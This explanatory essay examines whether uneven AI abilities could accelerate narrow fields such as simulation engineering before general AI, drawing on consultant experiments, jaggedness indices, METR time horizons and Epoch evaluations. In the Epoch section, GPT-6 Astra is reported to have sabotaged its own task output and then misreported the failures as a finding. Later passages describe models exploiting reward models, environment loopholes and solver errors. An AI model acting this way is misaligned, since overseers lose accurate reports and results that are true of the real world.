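# Whether AI can speed up narrow fields such as simulation engineering before general AI arrives: the jagged frontier argument

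## What the argument claims

AI does some kinds of work far better than others, and its strengths and weaknesses do not match what people find easy or hard. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) gives an example from 2024, when the best language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) scored around 50% on a set of PhD-level science questions. The same models struggled to identify whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they call the boundary between what AI can and cannot do the jagged frontier.

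According to the jagged frontier argument, if AI is already very good at some kinds of work, technical fields that consist mostly of such work could speed up well before any system matches skilled people at every kind of work. Programming and mathematics are the usual examples. Simulation engineering is a less familiar one, in which engineers build, run and check computer models of physical systems, such as the airflow around a car or the stress in a bridge.

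Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI ability is uneven. Compared with the human pattern, it has high peaks and deep gaps.
2. The peaks cover much of the work in certain technical fields.
3. Speed on those tasks raises the output of the whole field.
4. This happens, and lasts for some time, before general AI, meaning AI that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive work.

Therefore some fields accelerate first, while AI stays weak elsewhere.

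Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but any of the others could be false on its own. AI might excel only at scattered tasks that don't make up most of anyone's job. People in a field might write ten times as much code without finishing more projects. Or AI might improve at its weak areas so quickly that its progress stops being uneven before anyone has reorganised their work around it.

### The consultants of 2023

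The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from business research. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff. Three of the nine authors worked for the firm. After a baseline test, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

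The consultants worked on two kinds of assignment. The first was a set of 18 small tasks for a fictional shoe company, such as proposing ten ideas for a neglected market, dividing customers into groups, drafting a press release, and writing a memo to motivate staff. The second was a brand strategy case in which they had to reconcile a spreadsheet with easily missed hints in interview notes.

On the shoe company work, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster, and human graders rated their output about 32% higher. These figures come from Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), which summarizes the version published in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. The first draft put the quality gain at 40%. The weaker half of the consultants improved by 31% and the stronger half by 11%.

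In the brand case, by contrast, consultants did worse with GPT-4. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6%, and those who had also received the introduction to prompting 60%. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

Ethan Mollick, one of the authors, explained the image behind the name in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (2023). He compared the limit of AI's abilities to a fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. AI can do the tasks inside the wall, and the harder people judge a task to be, the farther it lies from the centre. A sonnet and a poem of exactly 50 words seem about equally hard, but GPT-4 wrote good sonnets and kept miscounting the 50 words, because it handles text in chunks called tokens that do not match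 words. Users can't see the wall, so they find out where it runs mostly by making mistakes.

Mollick also reports that the team chose the brand case because GPT-4 would get it wrong, and that they had trouble finding such a case. The experiment did show that two tasks in the same job, of similar difficulty to a person, can fall on opposite sides of the frontier. But because the case was chosen this way, the experiment could not show what share of a consultant's work lies on each side, which premise 2 depends on. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the percentages are out of date.

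The observation that AI's abilities are uneven is much older than the phrase "jagged frontier". The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts Moravec as a forerunner. Because people are uneven too, the paper calls a model jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. By this definition, a model that was equally superhuman at everything would not be jagged at all. The paper also proposes an index that sums up a model's difference from the human pattern in a single number.

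*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists among its open questions whether jaggedness is merely a by-product of measuring machines against people. The argument here doesn't depend much on the answer, because people divided technical work into jobs and steps that suit people. Whatever the reason for AI's uneven abilities, it will fit some parts of an engineering office's work much better than others.

### An ordinary simulation job

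Suppose a car maker wants to know how much air resistance a new body will meet at motorway speed. The drag force is

F = ½ × ρ × v² × C × A

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the frontal area of the car and C the drag coefficient, a number that depends on the shape. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, a speed of 30 metres per second, an area of 2.2 square metres and a coefficient of 0.30, the force comes to about 356 newtons. Everything in the formula except C is easy to measure or look up. The simulation is there to find C, and the job runs roughly like this:

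1. Geometry: an engineer takes the body shape from the design software, closes the gaps between panels and deletes details too small to matter.
2. Mesh: a program fills the air around the car with small cells, often tens of millions of them, packed most tightly near the surface, where the flow changes fastest.
3. Equations and boundary conditions: the engineer picks the equations of fluid motion and an approximation for turbulence, since following every eddy would take far too much computing. The engineer also fixes what happens at the edges. Air enters at 30 metres per second, the road moves under the car at the same speed, and the wheels turn.
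4. Solver run: the solver, a program that computes an approximate solution to the equations, adjusts pressure and velocity in every cell until the values settle. It then adds up pressure and friction over the body to get the force. This can take hours on many processors.
5. Validation: the team checks the result against the physical world, usually by measuring a model or a full-size car in a wind tunnel.
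6. Design decision: somebody decides whether to lower the rear of the roof, weighing the drag against headroom, boot space, cost and looks. Then the job often starts again with the new shape.

Simulation engineers work in files and commands up to and including the solver run. The field therefore looks promising for AI, given Toner's reasons for expecting jaggedness to continue. She argues that AI does well where results are easy to check, the relevant background fits into the model's input as text, nobody is trying to trick the model, and the work involves little physical handling. A simulation set-up is mostly text and numbers, and nobody is trying to trick the model. As a contrasting case, Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University, a job that requires using several awkward web portals, working from partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing whom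 to call.

Simulation results are harder to check. A solver can settle on a wrong drag figure without reporting an error, for instance because the turbulence approximation misplaces the point where air separates from the rear window. Only a measurement will reveal the mistake. This makes the field a good test of the argument. Pure mathematics isn't checked by physical measurement, so success there leaves open whether fast digital work carries over to physical things. At the other extreme is the kind of chemistry Toner's husband does, where he machines a part, finds that it doesn't quite work, and machines another. Simulation engineering falls between the two, because most of the hours are spent on digital work but the answer still has to be true of a real car.

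### What "acceleration" can mean

People use the word for three quite different things, and it is easy to prove one and believe one has proved another.

The most modest claim is that a task takes less time, such as meshing a car in an hour instead of two days. The consultant experiment measured something like this, but other cases are far more extreme. In *The Shape of AI* (2025), Mollick cites a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large surveys of medical evidence. That work would take one person about twelve years by ordinary methods.

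The argument predicts "narrow acceleration", a lasting rise in a whole field's output that AI causes while it is still weak elsewhere. An example would be an industry that completes 100 validated body designs a year, adopts AI, and from then on completes 150 a year.

In the strongest sense, acceleration means a rate that keeps rising, for example from 100 designs to 150, then 225, then 338. This requires a field's results to speed up its own future work. AI research might have such a loop, since better AI can help build better AI. Car aerodynamics mostly lacks one, because a sleeker car does not make the next simulation faster. The jagged frontier argument does not depend on this stronger claim, so evidence against the claim is not an objection to acceleration in narrow fields.

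Premise 3 is that doing tasks faster makes the whole field more productive. This can fail wherever a slow step limits the overall pace. In Mollick's example from medicine, AI could multiply the number of good drug ideas by ten, but researchers would still have to recruit patients for clinical trials, dose them and wait for the results.

### Narrow AI is something else

The older term "narrow AI" means a system built for one kind of job, such as a chess program. A learned surrogate is also narrow AI. It is a neural network trained on solver output to predict a car's drag from its shape without running the solver, and it is useless for anything other than the flows it has learned. A coding agent, by contrast, is a general language model that can also do unrelated work, such as writing a press release for the car. It writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, so it can operate the meshing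 program and the solver much as an engineer does.

Either a specialised system or a general model could speed up a narrow field, so the speed-up alone doesn't show how broad the system's abilities are. The kind of system matters when judging what the speed-up suggests about future AI. Chess programs overtook the best human players decades ago, and general AI did not follow. If a general model became excellent at engineering, that would be at least some evidence about its other abilities, though the evidence would be limited because a model with a jagged profile can be strong in one area and weak in another.

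Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Their practical reason is that a system with limited capacity gains more on a task when it does not have to use that capacity for unrelated ones. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because it averages over all conceivable problems, and the ones engineers face have much structure in common. The capacity argument is stronger, and if it is right, surrogate models may bring some of the first gains in simulation.

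There is also a wide range between narrow and general AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale on which level 3 is success across several domains, level 4 covers most human cognitive domains, and level 5 covers all of them. General AI in the sense used in premise 4 falls somewhere between levels 4 and 5.

### Before general AI, and for how long

Other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and treats a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,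 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI economically, as a system that does most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do.

Some prominent people think AGI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

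How much premise 4 asserts depends on the definition of general AI. If general AI requires parity across the whole human profile, an uneven system fails automatically, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes of the systems tested in 2025. The claim that a field sped up "before general AI" is then almost trivially true, because any speedup that happens while one deep gap remains comes before general AI. On the economic standard, a system could qualify with some of its gaps intact, so the claim is harder to establish.

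Under either definition, the substantive claim is that the uneven period will last for some time. Toner thinks it may, though she grants that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all things. She also describes the opposing view, that once AI can automate AI research, it will do the research needed to fix its own weaknesses, and she says the people who expect this "might be right". Mollick describes another version from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that human ability is more or less fixed while AI's is growing fast, so AI will soon be better than any person even at its weakest tasks. The frontier would still be jagged, but the unevenness would matter little in practice.

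Mollick replies that some gaps may be stubborn, above all the inability of language models to learn permanently from the work they do. But hard mathematics, another of his examples, was outside the frontier until the AI companies made it a priority, and then it moved inside quickly. A weakness that holds back a valuable product attracts money and researchers, so the most commercially important gaps may close soonest. If AI stayed uneven for a year, a car maker might have time to automate meshing and try out a surrogate model, but it would probably need longer to change how many designs it validates and how it books the wind tunnel.

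## How unevenness in AI ability is measured

The first premise is the least disputed, but the rest of the argument depends on how large the gaps in AI's abilities are and whether they are closing. The consultant experiment found tasks on both sides of the frontier but did not measure how far each task was from it. That distance is hard to measure because scores on maths contests and picture puzzles are in different units.

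### Counting in human standard deviations

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, put both scores on a human scale. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which is roughly the typical distance of people's scores from their average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 is average human performance, and a z of 2 beats about 98% of people if their scores follow the usual bell curve. Morris and colleagues then clip the extremes, for example so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 as −3. Otherwise a task like multiplying twenty-digit numbers, at which computers are absurdly better than people, would swamp everything else. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

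J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

With clipping at 3, the index runs from 0, for a model with an even profile, to 3, for a model that scores +3 on half the tasks and −3 on the rest.

The worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is an American school mathematics contest with 15 questions. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples.

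| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. That distance is 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives an index of 1.50, and 1.82 for Gemini 3 Pro, which gives 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests but improved much more on the puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

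Gemini 2.5 Pro had a large gap between its two results, ranking near the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. Two tasks can't show how jagged the model was overall, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration. The fall in the index from 1.50 to 0.91 is also partly an effect of the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of the 15 points in mathematics, so a successor could gain at most about half a standard deviation there, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. A model with perfect marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47. The index was therefore likely to fall as models approached full marks, regardless of how their ability changed in mathematics harder than a school contest.

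The human baseline matters just as much. People who take the AIME have already qualified through an earlier contest, while the puzzle scores come from ordinary adults, most of whom would get hardly any AIME questions right. Measured against ordinary adults, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would be 2.01 and 1.26.

How uneven a model looks also depends on which tasks are tested. Both models would probably have looked smooth if the second test had been another maths contest, and they would have looked extremely jagged if it had been loading a dishwasher. Morris and colleagues discuss choosing tasks from cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, from practical skills, or from what people actually use AI for. For practical skills, an American catalogue lists 232 work activities and a European one lists about 14,000 skills. For simulation engineering,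 the useful list would be the steps of the job, from cleaning up the geometry to the design decision, with practising engineers as the baseline. Testing the model together with its tools would also make sense, because being bad at arithmetic matters little if the model can run a program to do the sums.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, which gives different tasks a common unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

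The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the AI model six times on every task. Then it fits an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

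where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If k were 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents typically finish several times faster. The human times come from people who started each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an 8-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

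Even within software, the time a task takes a human only roughly predicts whether a model can do it. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which put its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The averaged curve hides this variation among tasks of similar length.

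When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it found that the best models' horizon had doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023. These rates amount to 3.6-fold and almost 7-fold growth a year. With the older collection, the estimated doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Much of the difference between the two estimates came from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

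By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had only estimated the human time for 26 of those, not measured it. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March that guess already looked too low. The same month, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May METR warned that it considered figures above 16 hours unreliable.

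METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main results from the news site The Information, which reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

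The growth rate of these time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could have arisen if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

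A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January figures, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has one of an hour. Models moved through the easier range during the period that produced the 131-day doubling time, so some of that speed was probably due to the similar difficulty of the tasks.

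### Comparing fields

METR's tasks are mostly in software, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. When METR compared other domains, it found similar exponential growth in horizons, but their lengths were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

This is probably the best evidence for the first premise. It also has a less obvious consequence for the fourth, which is that a large gap between fields in hours of work can amount to a fairly short delay. Suppose that AI's horizon in one field is 100 times longer than in another, and that both double every 3.6 months. The weaker field needs 6.6 doublings to reach the stronger one's current level, which takes two years. At the older rate of one doubling every 196 days, it would take more than three and a half years. Because the stronger field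 keeps improving at the same rate, the gap stays hundredfold and the weaker field stays two years behind.

The calculation assumes that the weaker field has a time horizon, but some work is hard to score that way. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An engineer deciding which simulation is worth running faces a similar choice, though METR's tasks come from AI research.

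### One number for everything

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark (a standard test for AI) a difficulty rating, chosen to predict the models' results on many different tests as closely as possible. This can work only if a general factor lies behind most of the results. If AI's abilities were unrelated, a model's result in programming would not help predict its result in chemistry.

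The case for a general factor is fairly strong. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 versions of 19 language models general and scientific questions, and had them give as many distinct, sensible ideas as they could in answer to each. Results on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variation. The models were older ones, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the correlation is high enough that a general factor should be taken seriously.

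Still, a general factor among models is compatible with abilities that are very jagged compared with people's. For example, three successive models might score 70, 80 and 90 in programming and 10, 15 and 20 at reading a wiring diagram, while an ordinary technician scores 50 and 95. A single number would rank the models perfectly on both tests, yet all three would be more lopsided than the technician. The Epoch index describes how models differ from one another, so it does not count against the first premise, which is about how they differ from people. The index is more relevant to how long the unevenness lasts, because if abilities tend to rise together, progress where models are strong usually comes with some progress where they are weak.

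When Epoch splits the index by field, its figures show that models differ in more than their general level. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The six-point gap between the two fields is larger than Astra's four-point overall lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

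Two months later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 technical and professional fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they rated it bad at software engineering. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for simulation scripts could easily pick the wrong one.

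### Epoch tries to automate itself

Benchmarks tend to use work that a program can grade, so Epoch also tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and had people grade the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the percentage of the requirements Epoch would apply to a human employee that the model met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

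A manager would still send back work that meets 65% of the requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output at so short a length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given plenty of examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. In general, the models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work.

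Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, meaning work that Epoch would accept from its own staff. Even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the benchmark-based Epoch Capabilities Index, fell short.

It is easy to read too much into the October results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. With so few tasks, a couple of bad results can move an average a long way. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If testers drop the tasks that AI has mastered, its failure on all the remaining ones is less surprising.

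The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's and count it only if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of the projects than earlier ones did, so AI performance is also improving on work that people have to grade.

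### Are the gaps closing?

Some gaps in AI ability have closed quickly. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still listed unfamiliar puzzles among the lasting human advantages. Its evidence was ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles in the Gemini example, on which the best systems had scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 99.9% on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems in mathematics, where AI was already strong.

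AI scores lower in other areas. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simulation engineers would notice this weakness because many engineering packages still depend on menus and mouse clicks. Margondai and colleagues cite a figure of 12% for robots attempting real household tasks.

The gaps have also changed in kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He had it rebuild a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The scholarship was sound, as far as he could check, but the first version was joyless and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. This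 is one professor's impression of one model, though it fits METR's and Epoch's results well.

Mathur and colleagues found some evidence that more capable models are more uneven. Their stronger models produced many scientific ideas on some questions and very few on others, while the weaker ones produced few on every question. But the stronger models' wider spread is partly expected when the measure is a count. A model that averages two ideas per question can't fall far below its average, because it can't produce fewer than zero.

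How uneven AI ability appears also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. If so, a test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, and it is hard to say whether the gap between two abilities is narrowing. The jaggedness index treats one standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in visual puzzles, which is a convention. The choice of what to measure is also biased. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, but warned that the speed-up may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify.

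On balance, the gaps in AI ability are closing fast on well-defined computer tasks and more slowly in judgment and physical work. The progress on freelance projects suggests that AI may soon be able to do even work that people have to grade.

Either answer causes some trouble for the jagged frontier argument. If AI's ability profile smooths out quickly, AI will cover more of each field's work. That supports the second premise but undermines the fourth, that some fields speed up well before general AI arrives. Morris and colleagues suggest that smooth systems might leave most jobs unaffected until the systems become cheaper than people, and then replace workers rapidly. Work would then speed up across fields generally, without a long earlier period in which only some fields sped up.

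If AI ability stays uneven, narrow fields have more time to benefit before general AI arrives, but a field benefits only if its essential steps avoid AI's weak areas. Morris and colleagues think that very strong abilities in particular areas could transform some sectors long before general AI, provided the model also has enough memory and planning ability to use them. In the car maker's case, current measurements suggest that AI will be much better at writing the script that builds the mesh than at noticing that the drag figure looks wrong.

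## Why AI does best where results are cheap to check

One popular explanation of jaggedness is that AI gets good at whatever a program can check. For example, a program can check within seconds whether a script has built a mesh without errors, but checking the final drag figure takes a wind tunnel. If this explanation is right, premise 2 should hold in fields where most of the work can be checked quickly and reliably, and fail in fields where people have to wait for physical tests.

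In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that an AI can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation, which is weaker, or hope that skills carry over from tasks the AI has practised.

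### How a model learns from a score

Once a language model has learned from text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how this worked for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

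1. The model gets a question, such as a contest maths problem, and writes 16 separate answers, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives it 1 or 0. (It also gives points for correct formatting, which the example below ignores.)
3. The program compares each score r with the scores of the whole group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training adjusts the model so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

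If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% even though nobody showed the model how to reason.

The training run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. A computer can easily score that many when it only has to compare two numbers. If each score required an hour in a wind tunnel, a single tunnel would have to run nonstop for about 600 years.

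Formal mathematics suits this method especially well. In the proof-checking language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, taking off one point for each step so that shorter proofs scored higher. The team could check plenty of proofs but had too few problems, so they used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

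For software, the check is usually a set of tests that run the code and compare its output with the correct output. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) scored each attempt by the share of requested features that passed hidden tests, so 3 out of 12 scored 0.25. An attempt scored zero if it broke anything that had worked before. Programs can also check answers to problems with a numerical target. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, where a program can measure any proposed arrangement and rank it against the others.

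Clinical outcomes meet almost none of these conditions. Wei points out that anyone can invent a diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Patients also differ in many ways besides the treatment, so a single result is weak evidence. The choice of a research question is even harder to score. Experts disagree about which questions are good, a question's value may not be clear for a decade, and nobody can rerun that decade with a different question to compare.

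When answers are hard to check automatically, developers can use a reward model, a neural network that learns from examples of preferred answers to predict which answers people will like. Guo and colleagues did this for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training with the reward model could teach the main model to exploit its mistakes. *TGRL* (2026) proposes a more efficient form of reinforcement learning but does not claim that it works for tasks with noisy, delayed or hard-to-verify feedback.

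Even an automatic check takes work to build. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes producing 9,220 training tasks, each with a computing environment, a scoring program, a solution known to pass, and an audit for ways to cheat. The largest group of loopholes was in the environments where the tasks ran rather than in the tasks themselves.

### Other reasons for the unevenness

Checking is only one candidate, and the others make different predictions.

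The most obvious alternative explanation is the amount of training data. Margondai and colleagues note that children meet fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. If models need that much, they should do badly on rare material even when it is as easy to check as common material. Another possible explanation is task length. If it matters, success should fall as tasks get longer within a single field, even with the same kind of test throughout. METR's time horizons fit this prediction, but the effects of length and checking are hard to separate because a model can make far fewer practice attempts at a day-long task than at a one-minute one.

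If a model fails because it lacks context, giving it the right documents should improve its results without new training. For example, an engineer might know that last year's drag figures came from a faulty sensor, and the model might only need that information.

AI can fail at physical work even when success is easy to check, as it is when a robot loads a dishwasher. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) attributes this to evolution, which gave humans very efficient ways to see and move but no comparable gift for scientific reasoning. AI should therefore catch up with people sooner in science than in handling objects. On this view, AI could match human scientific reasoning early, even in fields where experiments are slow.

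If AI's progress in a field depends on how much developers invest in it, AI should improve suddenly once a company decides that a weakness matters, as happened with hard mathematics. It should also stay weak in fields where there is no money to be made, even if the checks are good.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, adds that AI's usefulness depends on the consequences of its errors. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says he has found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online. A reader can ignore a bad paragraph, but a wrong purchase costs money. This factor explains where people use AI better than it explains what AI can do, and it implies that people won't use some capable systems.

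These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models rate 17,951 tasks from American job descriptions on eight features that make reinforcement learning feasible, such as a definite check, quick feedback and a setting that a computer can simulate. One common factor accounted for 69% of the variation in the ratings. Some of that may be a halo effect, in which a general impression that a task suits AI raises its score on every feature. Still, a ranking of tasks by ease of checking could match where AI does well even if another cause were mainly responsible.

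### Five fields in order

Ranked by how cheap, fast and reliable their checks are, the fields come out roughly as follows.

| Field | Usual check | Time for one check | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker goes through every step | Often seconds | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
| Software | Tests run the code | Seconds to hours | The tests may miss cases that matter |
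| Simulation engineering | A solver run, then a physical measurement | Hours for the solver, often weeks for the measurement | Without the measurement, the result may be false of the real object |
| Laboratory biology | An experiment on cells, molecules or animals | Days to months | The result may not repeat in another laboratory |
| Clinical medicine | A trial with patients | Usually years | The benefit may not hold for other patients |

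Costs rise in about the same order, from a fraction of a cent for many proof checks to many millions of dollars for a large trial.

In simulation engineering, checking how a simulation is set up is about as easy as checking software, but validating it is closer to laboratory work. A solver can also score a design easily, but an AI model that trains on these scores may learn to exploit the solver's errors. For example, it might find a car body whose computed drag is low only because the mesh is too coarse behind the rear window.

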